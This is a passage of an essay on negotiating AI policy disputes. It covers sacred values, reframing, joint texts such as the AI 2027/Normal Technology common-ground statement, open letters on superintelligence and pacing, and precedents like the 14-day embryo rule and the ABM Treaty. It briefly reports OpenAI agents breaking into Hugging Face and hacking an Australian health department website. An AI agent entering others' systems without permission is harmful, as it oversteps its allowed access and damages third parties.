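Most people's views on AI probably aren't sacred. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which the public weighed risks against benefits and gave the benefits more weight. *Conditional Values* (2026) grouped people by their broader values and found both favourable and unfavourable views of AI in every group. But negotiators are more likely to meet committed advocates, who are the most likely to have come to treat their preferences as matters of principle.

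### When the opponent makes the offer

An offer can also fail because of who made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the original experiment, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of the pedestrians thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

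Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Gorbachev knew more than a pedestrian about Soviet weapons, and he was unlikely to propose a plan that harmed his own side. So anyone who thinks that whatever helps one side hurts the other should value his offer less. But it is a mistake to apply this reasoning when both sides can gain. Investors may have made this mistake when they dismissed the AI companies' talk of a slowdown, because a slowdown could help both some companies and the public.

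In the experiment, attributing the plan to analysts instead of Gorbachev closed 36 percentage points of the 46-point gap in support between attributing it to him and to Reagan. A convener can use this effect by asking each party privately what it could accept, then presenting a proposal as the convener's own. Both parties have to believe the convener is neutral, which is hard in the AI dispute because many people who know the technology have worked for developers or take money from one of the camps. Even with a neutral proposer, each party should ask who gains from the terms.

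A neutral person cannot make a symbolic concession, though. Israel's apology would have meant little to Palestinian refugees if it had come from a Norwegian mediator. It therefore seems best for a neutral convener to propose the practical terms and for the opponents to acknowledge each other's values.

### Arguing from the listener's values

People usually defend a policy with the values that convinced them. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only about 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress. Conservatives who had to persuade liberals to make English the official language did no better. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the listener's values. In Feinberg and Willer's experiments, conservatives responded better to the argument that same-sex couples are patriotic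 Americans than to one about fairness.

How much difference this makes is less certain. The replication *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* describes earlier studies in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity weakened the link between being conservative and caring less about the environment. That link can weaken even if no conservative changes their mind. Suppose average support for a policy is 80 among liberals and 50 among conservatives. If a patriotic message lowers liberals' support to 70, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. An advocate should therefore check how support changed among both the intended listeners and existing supporters.

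Reframing may be even harder with AI. If people with similar values disagree about AI, as they do in *Conditional Values*, a speaker who picks an argument by guessing at a listener's politics will often pick the wrong one. Some people may also stop listening before the argument begins. One participant in the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) said that he switches off completely when he hears "catastrophic" or other big-sounding words.

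The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly advises advocates to start with shared values, such as the wish for reliable technology, to avoid jargon, and to listen first. It then suggests linking the listener's worries to AI safety. For example, a fear of unemployment may really be a fear of losing control over one's life, which advocates can connect to humanity losing control to machines. The advice to listen is good, but linking worries this way can backfire. A union member worried about wages may simply want higher wages, and may resent being told her real worry is something else. The guide itself warns that people shut down when someone treats them as a "potential convert".

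Reframing becomes manipulation when it works only because the listener doesn't know something the speaker does. Drawing on Friis and Riley's survey, the HBS AI Institute recommends keeping people involved in morally sensitive tasks and framing AI as augmentation, not replacement. That framing can be honest or manipulative, depending on the working conditions. "Augmentation" is accurate and answers a real objection if a nurse can overrule the system and has time to do so, but it hides what she objected to if she has to approve 400 decisions an hour.

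People can honestly argue from premises they don't hold. An atheist can tell a bishop that Catholic teaching on human dignity supports inspections. Rawls allowed such arguments in his later work, provided that people are open about what they are doing. The atheist should also think the argument is sound by Catholic standards. To check, the atheist can ask whether the bishop would still agree after hearing the atheist's own reasons and seeing what the atheist tells other audiences. In talks with many parties, someone will probably compare these statements anyway.

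### What a negotiator can do

Negotiators often avoid addressing sacred values. According to Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, some emphasise tangible issues or leave the values until last, while others deny that such values exist and assume everyone has a price. Atran and Axelrod argue that leaving sacred values until last can block agreement even on ordinary matters. It seems better to find out early which refusals rest on sacred values.

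A negotiator who raises an offer to test whether a refusal is a matter of principle may cause the outrage they want to avoid. It is safer to ask people to explain their refusal. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) classifies answers about uses of AI by whether people weigh benefits against drawbacks or apply a rule, and a negotiator can listen for the same difference. The speed of a refusal is another clue. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because the person rules out the trade at once. Someone who only wants better terms is more likely to hesitate, ask questions or name conditions.

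Neither clue is reliable with professionals, who gain if others believe they cannot compromise. Past conduct is better evidence. The Lakota Sioux have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills despite their poverty, which is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic. If a developer says it defends the freedom to build on principle but lobbies for licences that would keep out smaller rivals, it is probably posturing.

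When the value does seem sacred, the next step is to acknowledge it sincerely, without asking for anything in return. In 1951 Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss compensation until West Germany publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews. Chancellor Adenauer's speech that September was evasive about how many Germans had been complicit, but it was enough for talks to begin. In contrast, Donald Rumsfeld's 2004 apology for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib blamed a few soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed it.

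A developer could acknowledge that people who never agreed to a risk of extinction have a right to object to it, however small the developer thinks the risk is. A safety group could acknowledge that some patients waiting for new treatments might die because of a pause. These statements would be more credible because opponents could quote them against the group that made them. But neither side should say anything it doesn't believe, because its later conduct will probably reveal that it was insincere.

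Parties who will not trade a principle can still bargain over how to carry it out. By 1945 the United States had promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, and the Japanese government insisted on preserving the emperor. The Americans kept the phrase and let him keep his title. The 14-day limit on embryo research also turned an argument about moral status into a rule that laboratories could follow. In AI negotiations, the parties can similarly keep the principle of "human control" and negotiate which decisions need a person, how long that person has to decide, what information they see, and whether they can stop the system.

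Parties can also negotiate how long an agreement lasts. Hamas leaders have proposed a *hudna*, a truce that the parties can renew indefinitely without Hamas ever recognising Israel. Similarly, a developer and a safety group could agree to a renewable two-year limit on training runs. Neither would have to give up its position on whether the developer may ever build a more powerful system. Many Israelis suspect that a *hudna* would only give Hamas time to prepare an attack, and a safety group could suspect that a developer would use the two years to stockpile chips. The terms would therefore have to specify what each party may do while the limit lasts.

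## Writing a text that people accept for different reasons

Parties to an agreement may accept the same sentence for reasons that contradict each other. In 1995, Cass Sunstein described such agreements as "incompletely theorized." In one of his examples, people support protecting endangered species for different reasons. One believes people have duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass a law without agreeing on the reasons for it. An overlapping consensus is more demanding, because each party's reasons must also be principled.

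Sunstein was thinking mostly about judges, who have to decide cases even if they never agree on a theory of justice. Two judges can agree that a tenant should win, one because she cares about fairness and the other because he cares about efficient contracts. Constitutions often state a principle people agree on but leave open how it applies. Nearly everyone supports freedom of speech, for example, but people disagree about whether it protects a particular advertisement. Sunstein used the same name for both kinds of agreement, but they have different weaknesses. The judges have settled one case but may disagree about the next, while citizens who share only a principle may be unable to settle any hard case with it.

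The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain retold a story he had heard about a meeting of a UNESCO national commission, where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights, "but on condition that no one asks us why". People often tell this story about the Declaration's drafters instead. The drafters did take a similar approach in the first article, which describes people as "endowed with reason and conscience" without naming God or nature as the source.

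The Declaration's silence about reasons only postponed the argument. The Declaration was not a binding treaty, and when governments tried to write one, they had to decide what a state owes its citizens. Western governments put civil and political rights first, while the Soviet bloc stressed economic and social ones. They ended up with two separate treaties, which the General Assembly did not adopt until 1966. A similar text for AI would probably revive the argument about reasons once somebody tried to make it binding.

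### The case for such agreements on AI

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed incompletely theorized agreements between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They proposed these agreements only where the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and people urgently need to act on a practical issue they share.

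Stix and Maas base their case on the assumption that researchers influence policy more when they present a united front. Officials who watch experts quarrel in public may start treating them as rival interest groups. Stix and Maas think this happened to nanotechnology, where a 2003 argument between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

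Stix and Maas suggest four policies that people concerned with AI's present effects and people concerned with its long-term effects could both support. One is a set of norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Some people would want these norms because criminals might exploit the research, and others because they fear the open release of far more advanced systems later. Another is a limit on AI that governments or companies use to shape what citizens believe. The first group worries about surveillance and commercial manipulation, while the second worries that one generation could use such technology to impose its values on all later ones. The other two are rules for military AI and measures against AI-generated disinformation.

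Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of this kind of agreement. First, it may be brittle, because nobody has worked out under what conditions it would break down. Second, it is a stopgap, and people who hurry to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to a better policy. Third, a carelessly written text may contain only vague principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which Stix and Maas contrast with a certification scheme that specifies the safety tests. They think a vague text is the worst outcome, since it discourages open argument and produces no policy.

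Stix and Maas also acknowledge that recommending such an agreement means claiming that AI is urgent and that the debate won't end soon, and that other people may dispute both claims. This difficulty matters more now than it did in 2021. Both of the groups they had in mind already wanted more regulation of AI, whereas an accelerationist who sees no emergency has little reason to set the debate aside.

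### A joint text from two opposed camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) records an agreement of this kind, though it does not use the name. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants looked for questions about the near future on which the two camps held strong and opposing views, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk Magazine published it on 12 November 2025. It probably helped that Carlini wrote the first draft, because he had written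 neither *AI 2027* nor *AI as Normal Technology*, so neither camp had to start from its opponent's wording.

The text has eleven points. The first five are mostly forecasts and the other six are mostly about policy. Several refer to "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

| Point | Type | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
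| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | Mostly shared: when AI automates one task, another task holds up the work |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Conditional forecast | Different: Kapoor and Narayanan would conclude that their framework had failed, while the others think it will probably happen within a decade |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will soon saturate | Forecast | Different: Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores reveal little about real jobs, while the others see some benchmarks as important evidence about automated AI research |
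| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast | Shared about failures, because rare errors are hard to eliminate, but different about AGI |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Forecast | Different: Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to earlier technologies, while the others expect it soon to outgrow them all |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Fact and research policy | Different: Kapoor and Narayanan trust other controls more, while the others expect those controls to fail against superhuman AI |
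| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Shared for now, but the *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Developers should accept transparency, audits and reporting | Policy | No separate reasons |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Policy | No separate reasons |
| 10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | Value judgement and policy | No separate reasons |
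| 11. Rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous | Policy | Different: the *AI 2027* authors expect such an acceleration, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect obstacles but want public oversight anyway |

Unlike the people in Maritain's story, the authors asked each other why and printed both answers, so a reader can see where the agreement is likely to break. On point 4, for example, the *AI 2027* authors accepted "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, as their median estimates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, the medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed to that sentence then. If his estimate became two years earlier again, he could no longer agree to it, which is the brittleness that Stix and Maas warned about.

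The agreement is also easier to explain than it first seems. Like the forecasters of 2023, the authors disagree mainly about the longer term. They were unusually willing to take part, and none of them controls a company or government that would have to carry out the six policies.

### How the forecasts have fared

The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and possibly also on ARC-AGI-3, which had not yet come out. This forecast looks likely to come true early. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the foundation reported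 that Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about benchmarks have some support too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Neither result does much to settle the dispute. Both camps expected scores to rise but disagree about what a high score means, so a correct forecast changes neither camp's view.

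It is too early to judge the forecast about unreliable agents. Its authors said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Agents do still need help with longer work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

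They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but this forecast looks less reliable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and some people would not count mathematics as science. But if the results hold up, both camps were probably too cautious, and agreeing with each other did not keep them from making the same mistake.

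At the end of the essay, the authors said they were working together on metrics that would show early on whether the world was heading for the future in *AI 2027* or the one Kapoor and Narayanan expect, and they told readers to "stay tuned". It is unclear whether they have published any. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later would have been a good time to use them, since people on each side took it as support for what they already believed.

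### Two texts for large coalitions

Five authors can revise a draft until they all accept it, but campaigners who want thousands of signatures need a shorter text. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is one sentence long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and strong public support for developing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the institute has since counted more than 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

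*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists a wide range of signatories: the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. Their reasons also vary widely. The former Irish president Mary Robinson fears for human rights and common humanity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that use AI to hook children and sell advertising. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary".

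The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from a different finding that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. People who want some regulation may still want their country to develop superintelligence first, so the 64% figure is a better guide to how many oppose a race.

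The second text, "Pacing the Frontier", was published by employees of leading AI companies on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

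*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267 were anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. One estimate based on LinkedIn profiles put them at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Although these shares are small, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

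OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also started to talk about pacing after the break-in. In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws took up the phrase in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to coordinate among themselves, whereas the employees had asked the federal government for help.

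President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). There is no clear evidence that either public text led to the bill, although at least one Google engineer who signed the July letter also backed it.

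### How these texts fail

People can read the same word in opposite senses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the superintelligence statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the same press release, Tegmark said experts "want to ban" superintelligence, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the same.

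"Superintelligence" has a similar problem. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release requires this only on "most" of them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is much broader and covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet that definition. Someone who supports a ban using the preamble's definition may be appalled by one using the bill's.

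Journalists also disagreed about what the July letter was for. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff wanted the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The last two accounts are closer to the letter's wording.

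The signatories also disagreed with one another. In their comments on the letter, one OpenAI researcher raised the possibility of an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee wrote that the United States should keep its edge. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing a "potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. An Anthropic engineer wrote that slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer, signed but asked for "much more clarity" about what "deliberate pacing" meant.

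The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. He thinks the organisers could not have said more without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop, reviewed the letter clause by clause and was less impressed. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean agents that hack other companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. In his view, engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would never announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes".

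One defense of vague wording is that the number of signatures itself changes what people know. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because the letter would make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. But Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped that people in the United States and China would all learn that the others also think "we need to slow this down". Many of his fellow signatories didn't think that. A company that slowed down because it took the signatures as a promise that others would follow could make an expensive mistake. This danger is related to spurious unanimity, where people support the same sentence because they disagree about what will happen.

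Other texts fail because they require too little of their signatories. If the US government ignored the July letter, the employees would be disappointed, but nobody would have broken a promise. A company could sign the letter and start its largest training run the same day. The letter can still be useful, since its purpose was to get work started, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing it.

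Agreement on a text can also break down when the reasons people left out begin to matter. The phrase "not lifted before" sets two necessary conditions for ending a prohibition on superintelligence, but leaves open whether meeting them would be enough. That probably helped Bengio and Moore sign the same sentence. If scientists agreed that they could build such a system safely and the public approved, Bengio might want to go ahead, while Moore could still consider it immoral. The July coalition may have started to divide already. The Google engineer who backed the Sanders bill had signed alongside Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to make sure no pause lasted forever.

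### Asking what would count as a breach

A drafter can look for these problems before anyone signs by asking whether both sides would name the same act as a breach. The drafter writes a list of things that a party might do and asks each side separately which of them would break the agreement. If the answers differ, the parties have agreed on words and still need to agree on what they mean. If neither side can name any act that would count, the text doesn't bind anyone. These are plausible answers for the texts above:

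| Text | Possible act | Would both sides call it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint text, point 8, on outside audits | A company finishes training a leading model that no outsider has examined | Very likely yes |
| Joint text, point 7, on critical systems | AI adjusts the cooling in a data centre, and engineers can overrule it | Unclear, because they may disagree about whether this is control |
| Statement on superintelligence | A company builds a model that beats everyone at most mental tasks, but not nearly all | Only if they use the definition in the press release |
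| "Pacing the Frontier" | A company doubles the size of its largest training run | No |

The list should include some acts that the parties would judge differently because their reasons differ. For the superintelligence statement, the drafter could ask Bengio and Moore whether a company would be in breach if it started building after both conditions had been met. For an agreement on inspections, the drafter could ask a safety group and a developer what should happen after five years without an alarm. The developer may think the inspections are no longer needed and should end, while the safety group may think they are the reason nothing went wrong. It is better to find this out during drafting, when the parties can still add an expiry date or a rule for renewal.

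The joint text's last point is that news of safety incidents should "flow quickly" to the public. In late September 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health department website in June. Kapoor and Kokotajlo could both support prompt reporting and still disagree about whether three months was quick. The text could instead require a company to notify a named regulator within 72 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered someone else's system without permission. Kapoor could accept this because he sees such incidents as security failures, and Kokotajlo because he wants early warning of AI that people can't control. Both would consider a report on the fifth day a violation. Whether OpenAI had broken the rule would depend on when it learned of the Australian hack, which an inspector could establish from its records.

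A rule this exact will attract fewer signatures than a call for prompt reporting. Some companies would object to the deadline, and others would ask whether a failed attempt counts. These objections are useful because they show which companies supported prompt reporting only while it was undefined. A campaigner who needs public attention may reasonably start with the vaguer call, then use the list of signatories to decide whom to invite to write the exact rule.

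## How earlier technology disputes were negotiated

Since 1990, a British rule has barred laboratories from keeping a human embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The people who argued over this rule disagreed about whether an embryo is a person, and they still do. Negotiators faced similarly wide disagreements over missile defence, genetically modified crops and solar geoengineering, with more mixed results.

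### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a specialist in embryo development, Anne McLaren.

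The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes witnesses who disagreed widely about the moral status of embryos. Some gave an embryo the same status as a child and held its life sacred, so that no medical benefit could outweigh it. Others saw a collection of cells with no claim to protection. The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins, because it thought the answers mixed facts with moral judgements. Instead, it asked how embryos should be treated, which people can sometimes agree on even when they disagree about what an embryo is.

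The committee still had to set a limit in days. It admitted that development is continuous and offers no precise cutoff, but it thought a precise limit would calm the public. Some groups wanted research to stop when an embryo would begin to implant in the womb, at about day 6. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, at about day 12. The British Medical Association proposed 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17. People who cared only about whether an embryo could feel pain could accept a limit a few days short of day 22 or 23, to be safe.

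*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the 14-day limit on embryo research to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when the Warnock committee settled on the "primitive streak", a heap of cells that appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so people who wanted a principle could say that no single individual exists yet. Warnock also had a practical reason. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

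The committee never reached a consensus. Three members opposed all research on embryos and four others opposed creating embryos for research, so only nine of the 16 supported the full recommendation. Members of Parliament (MPs) were divided too. One of them, Ian Percival, called for an early curb, either a moratorium or the 14-day limit, while Parliament made up its mind (Hansard, 1984). In 1985 MPs backed the principle of a bill to ban embryo research by 238 votes to 66, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

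People who thought such research was killing lost a vote without being persuaded that they were wrong. But they got a criminal penalty for breaking the limit, a regulator independent of the government, and a legal right to refuse to take part. The committee had found that people on all sides wanted some barrier but disagreed about where to put it. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's terms, this was a meta-consensus on the need for a limit, followed by a majority decision on what it should be.

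The rule has lasted partly because it is easy to check. Laboratories need a licence and must keep dated records that inspectors can read. The rule also restricted scientists very little for its first 26 years, because they could not keep an embryo alive for 14 days. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* describes how researchers then grew embryos for up to 13 days. After that, some commentators began to ask whether the limit should change.

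In 2024 the UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended extending the limit on human embryo research to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, began a review in early 2025 that included a citizens' summit. The review was still under way when the Council's *Key Messages*, a briefing for a debate in June 2026, reported growing calls for change. Wellcome, which funds the review, has long supported research in this field, and opponents of an extension may cite this to question the review's findings.

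The committee's different reasons for choosing 14 days now lead to different conclusions about 28. Someone who wanted a number that is easy to count can accept 28 days, but someone who relied on the primitive streak has no reason to. The first signs of a nervous system also appear before then, at 22 or 23 days. When the Nuffield Council on Bioethics began its review, its director, Danielle Hamm, said that the ethical considerations may be largely unchanged since 1990, while science and social norms have moved. The original agreement contained no test for deciding whether such changes justify a new limit, so both sides have to negotiate again almost from the beginning.

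### Missile defence

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that such anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems would make neither side safer. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would reach their targets in retaliation. If the attacker has no missile defences, the country needs 200 warheads that can survive the attack. If the attacker can shoot down half of them, the country needs 400. Once the country has built these, the attacker is in as much danger as before, despite having paid for a defence.

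When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain over lunch why limits on offensive weapons required limits on defenses. McNamara recalled in a 1986 WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that Kosygin went red in the face, pounded the table and said, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" McNamara said that Kosygin was sincere but wrong, and that American officials later proved to the Soviets why both kinds of limits were needed.

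Kosygin appears to have already known the argument that defences encourage the other side to build more offensive weapons. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an official's notes on a British record of talks in London in February 1967, in which Kosygin told the British prime minister he "fully understood" this. He also said he did not want to develop ABM systems, because they were very costly. But he rejected the American case for forgoing them, which he took to be that offensive weapons were cheaper. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people.

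Anderson (1967), in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, reports that by early March Kosygin had agreed to discuss a moratorium on missile defences. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin objected at Glassboro to a "commercial approach", but said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered offensive and defensive weapons together. Johnson and McNamara replied that they had meant both all along. But Kosygin also thought Vietnam and the Middle East should come first.

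So a moral objection, a misunderstanding and a quarrel about other wars divided the two sides, and a lecture on deterrence could at best remove the misunderstanding. The setting may have made even that harder. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his case in front of so many people. He added that diplomats could not respond effectively when opponents of an agreement, apparently the Soviet military, raised technical arguments.

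Scientists could discuss those technical arguments more easily. Since 1957 the Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs, officially as private individuals. At a 1964 meeting in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence, and the Soviet participants were mostly hostile. A smaller Soviet-American group continued the discussion over the following years. Official positions still came up at these meetings. The newsletter Pugwash (1967) summarises a Soviet paper that blamed slow progress on the American "military-industrial complex" and its wish to profit from the arms race. But some of the Soviet scientists also advised their government, and they could pass on arguments they accepted to people McNamara could not reach.

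The United States and the Soviet Union planned to announce formal talks in August 1968. According to the State Department, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of the announcement, and the talks did not begin until late 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each of them two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. They had also signed an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles on the same day as the treaty, so the limits covered both offensive and defensive weapons, as Soviet Premier Kosygin had asked. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A standing commission handled complaints.

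Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits the idea of arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and can influence policy. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders depended on these experts' theories and models. Governments selected some of the ideas, kept them and spread them abroad. Adler describes several factions among the experts, which disagreed on some points but shared common ground against rivals. The experts also had unusual access to power. McNamara brought several strategists from the research organisation RAND into the Pentagon and called his recruits his tutors.

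The rival explanation is that Soviet interests changed. By McNamara's count, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in 1961 and the Soviet Union about 300. Accepting a freeze then would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had around 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles, and the United States had 1,054. In a 1968 news commentary, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), a journalist argued that Soviet leaders had agreed to negotiate because they now felt equal. Cost gave both sides another reason to negotiate. American officials told their allies in 1967 that an anti-ballistic missile system would need an initial investment of $4 billion to $40 billion, according to the *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967). The American decision to start building one also gave Moscow an American program to try to bargain away.

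Interests seem to explain why the Soviet Union negotiated when it did better than they explain why it and the United States restricted missile defences. Equal powers could have capped only offensive missiles and built defences freely. The theory that defences fuel an arms race made banning them look sensible, and it probably helped Soviet officials who wanted a treaty argue against those who didn't. This division of credit is a judgement, since we can't know what would have happened without the Pugwash conferences.

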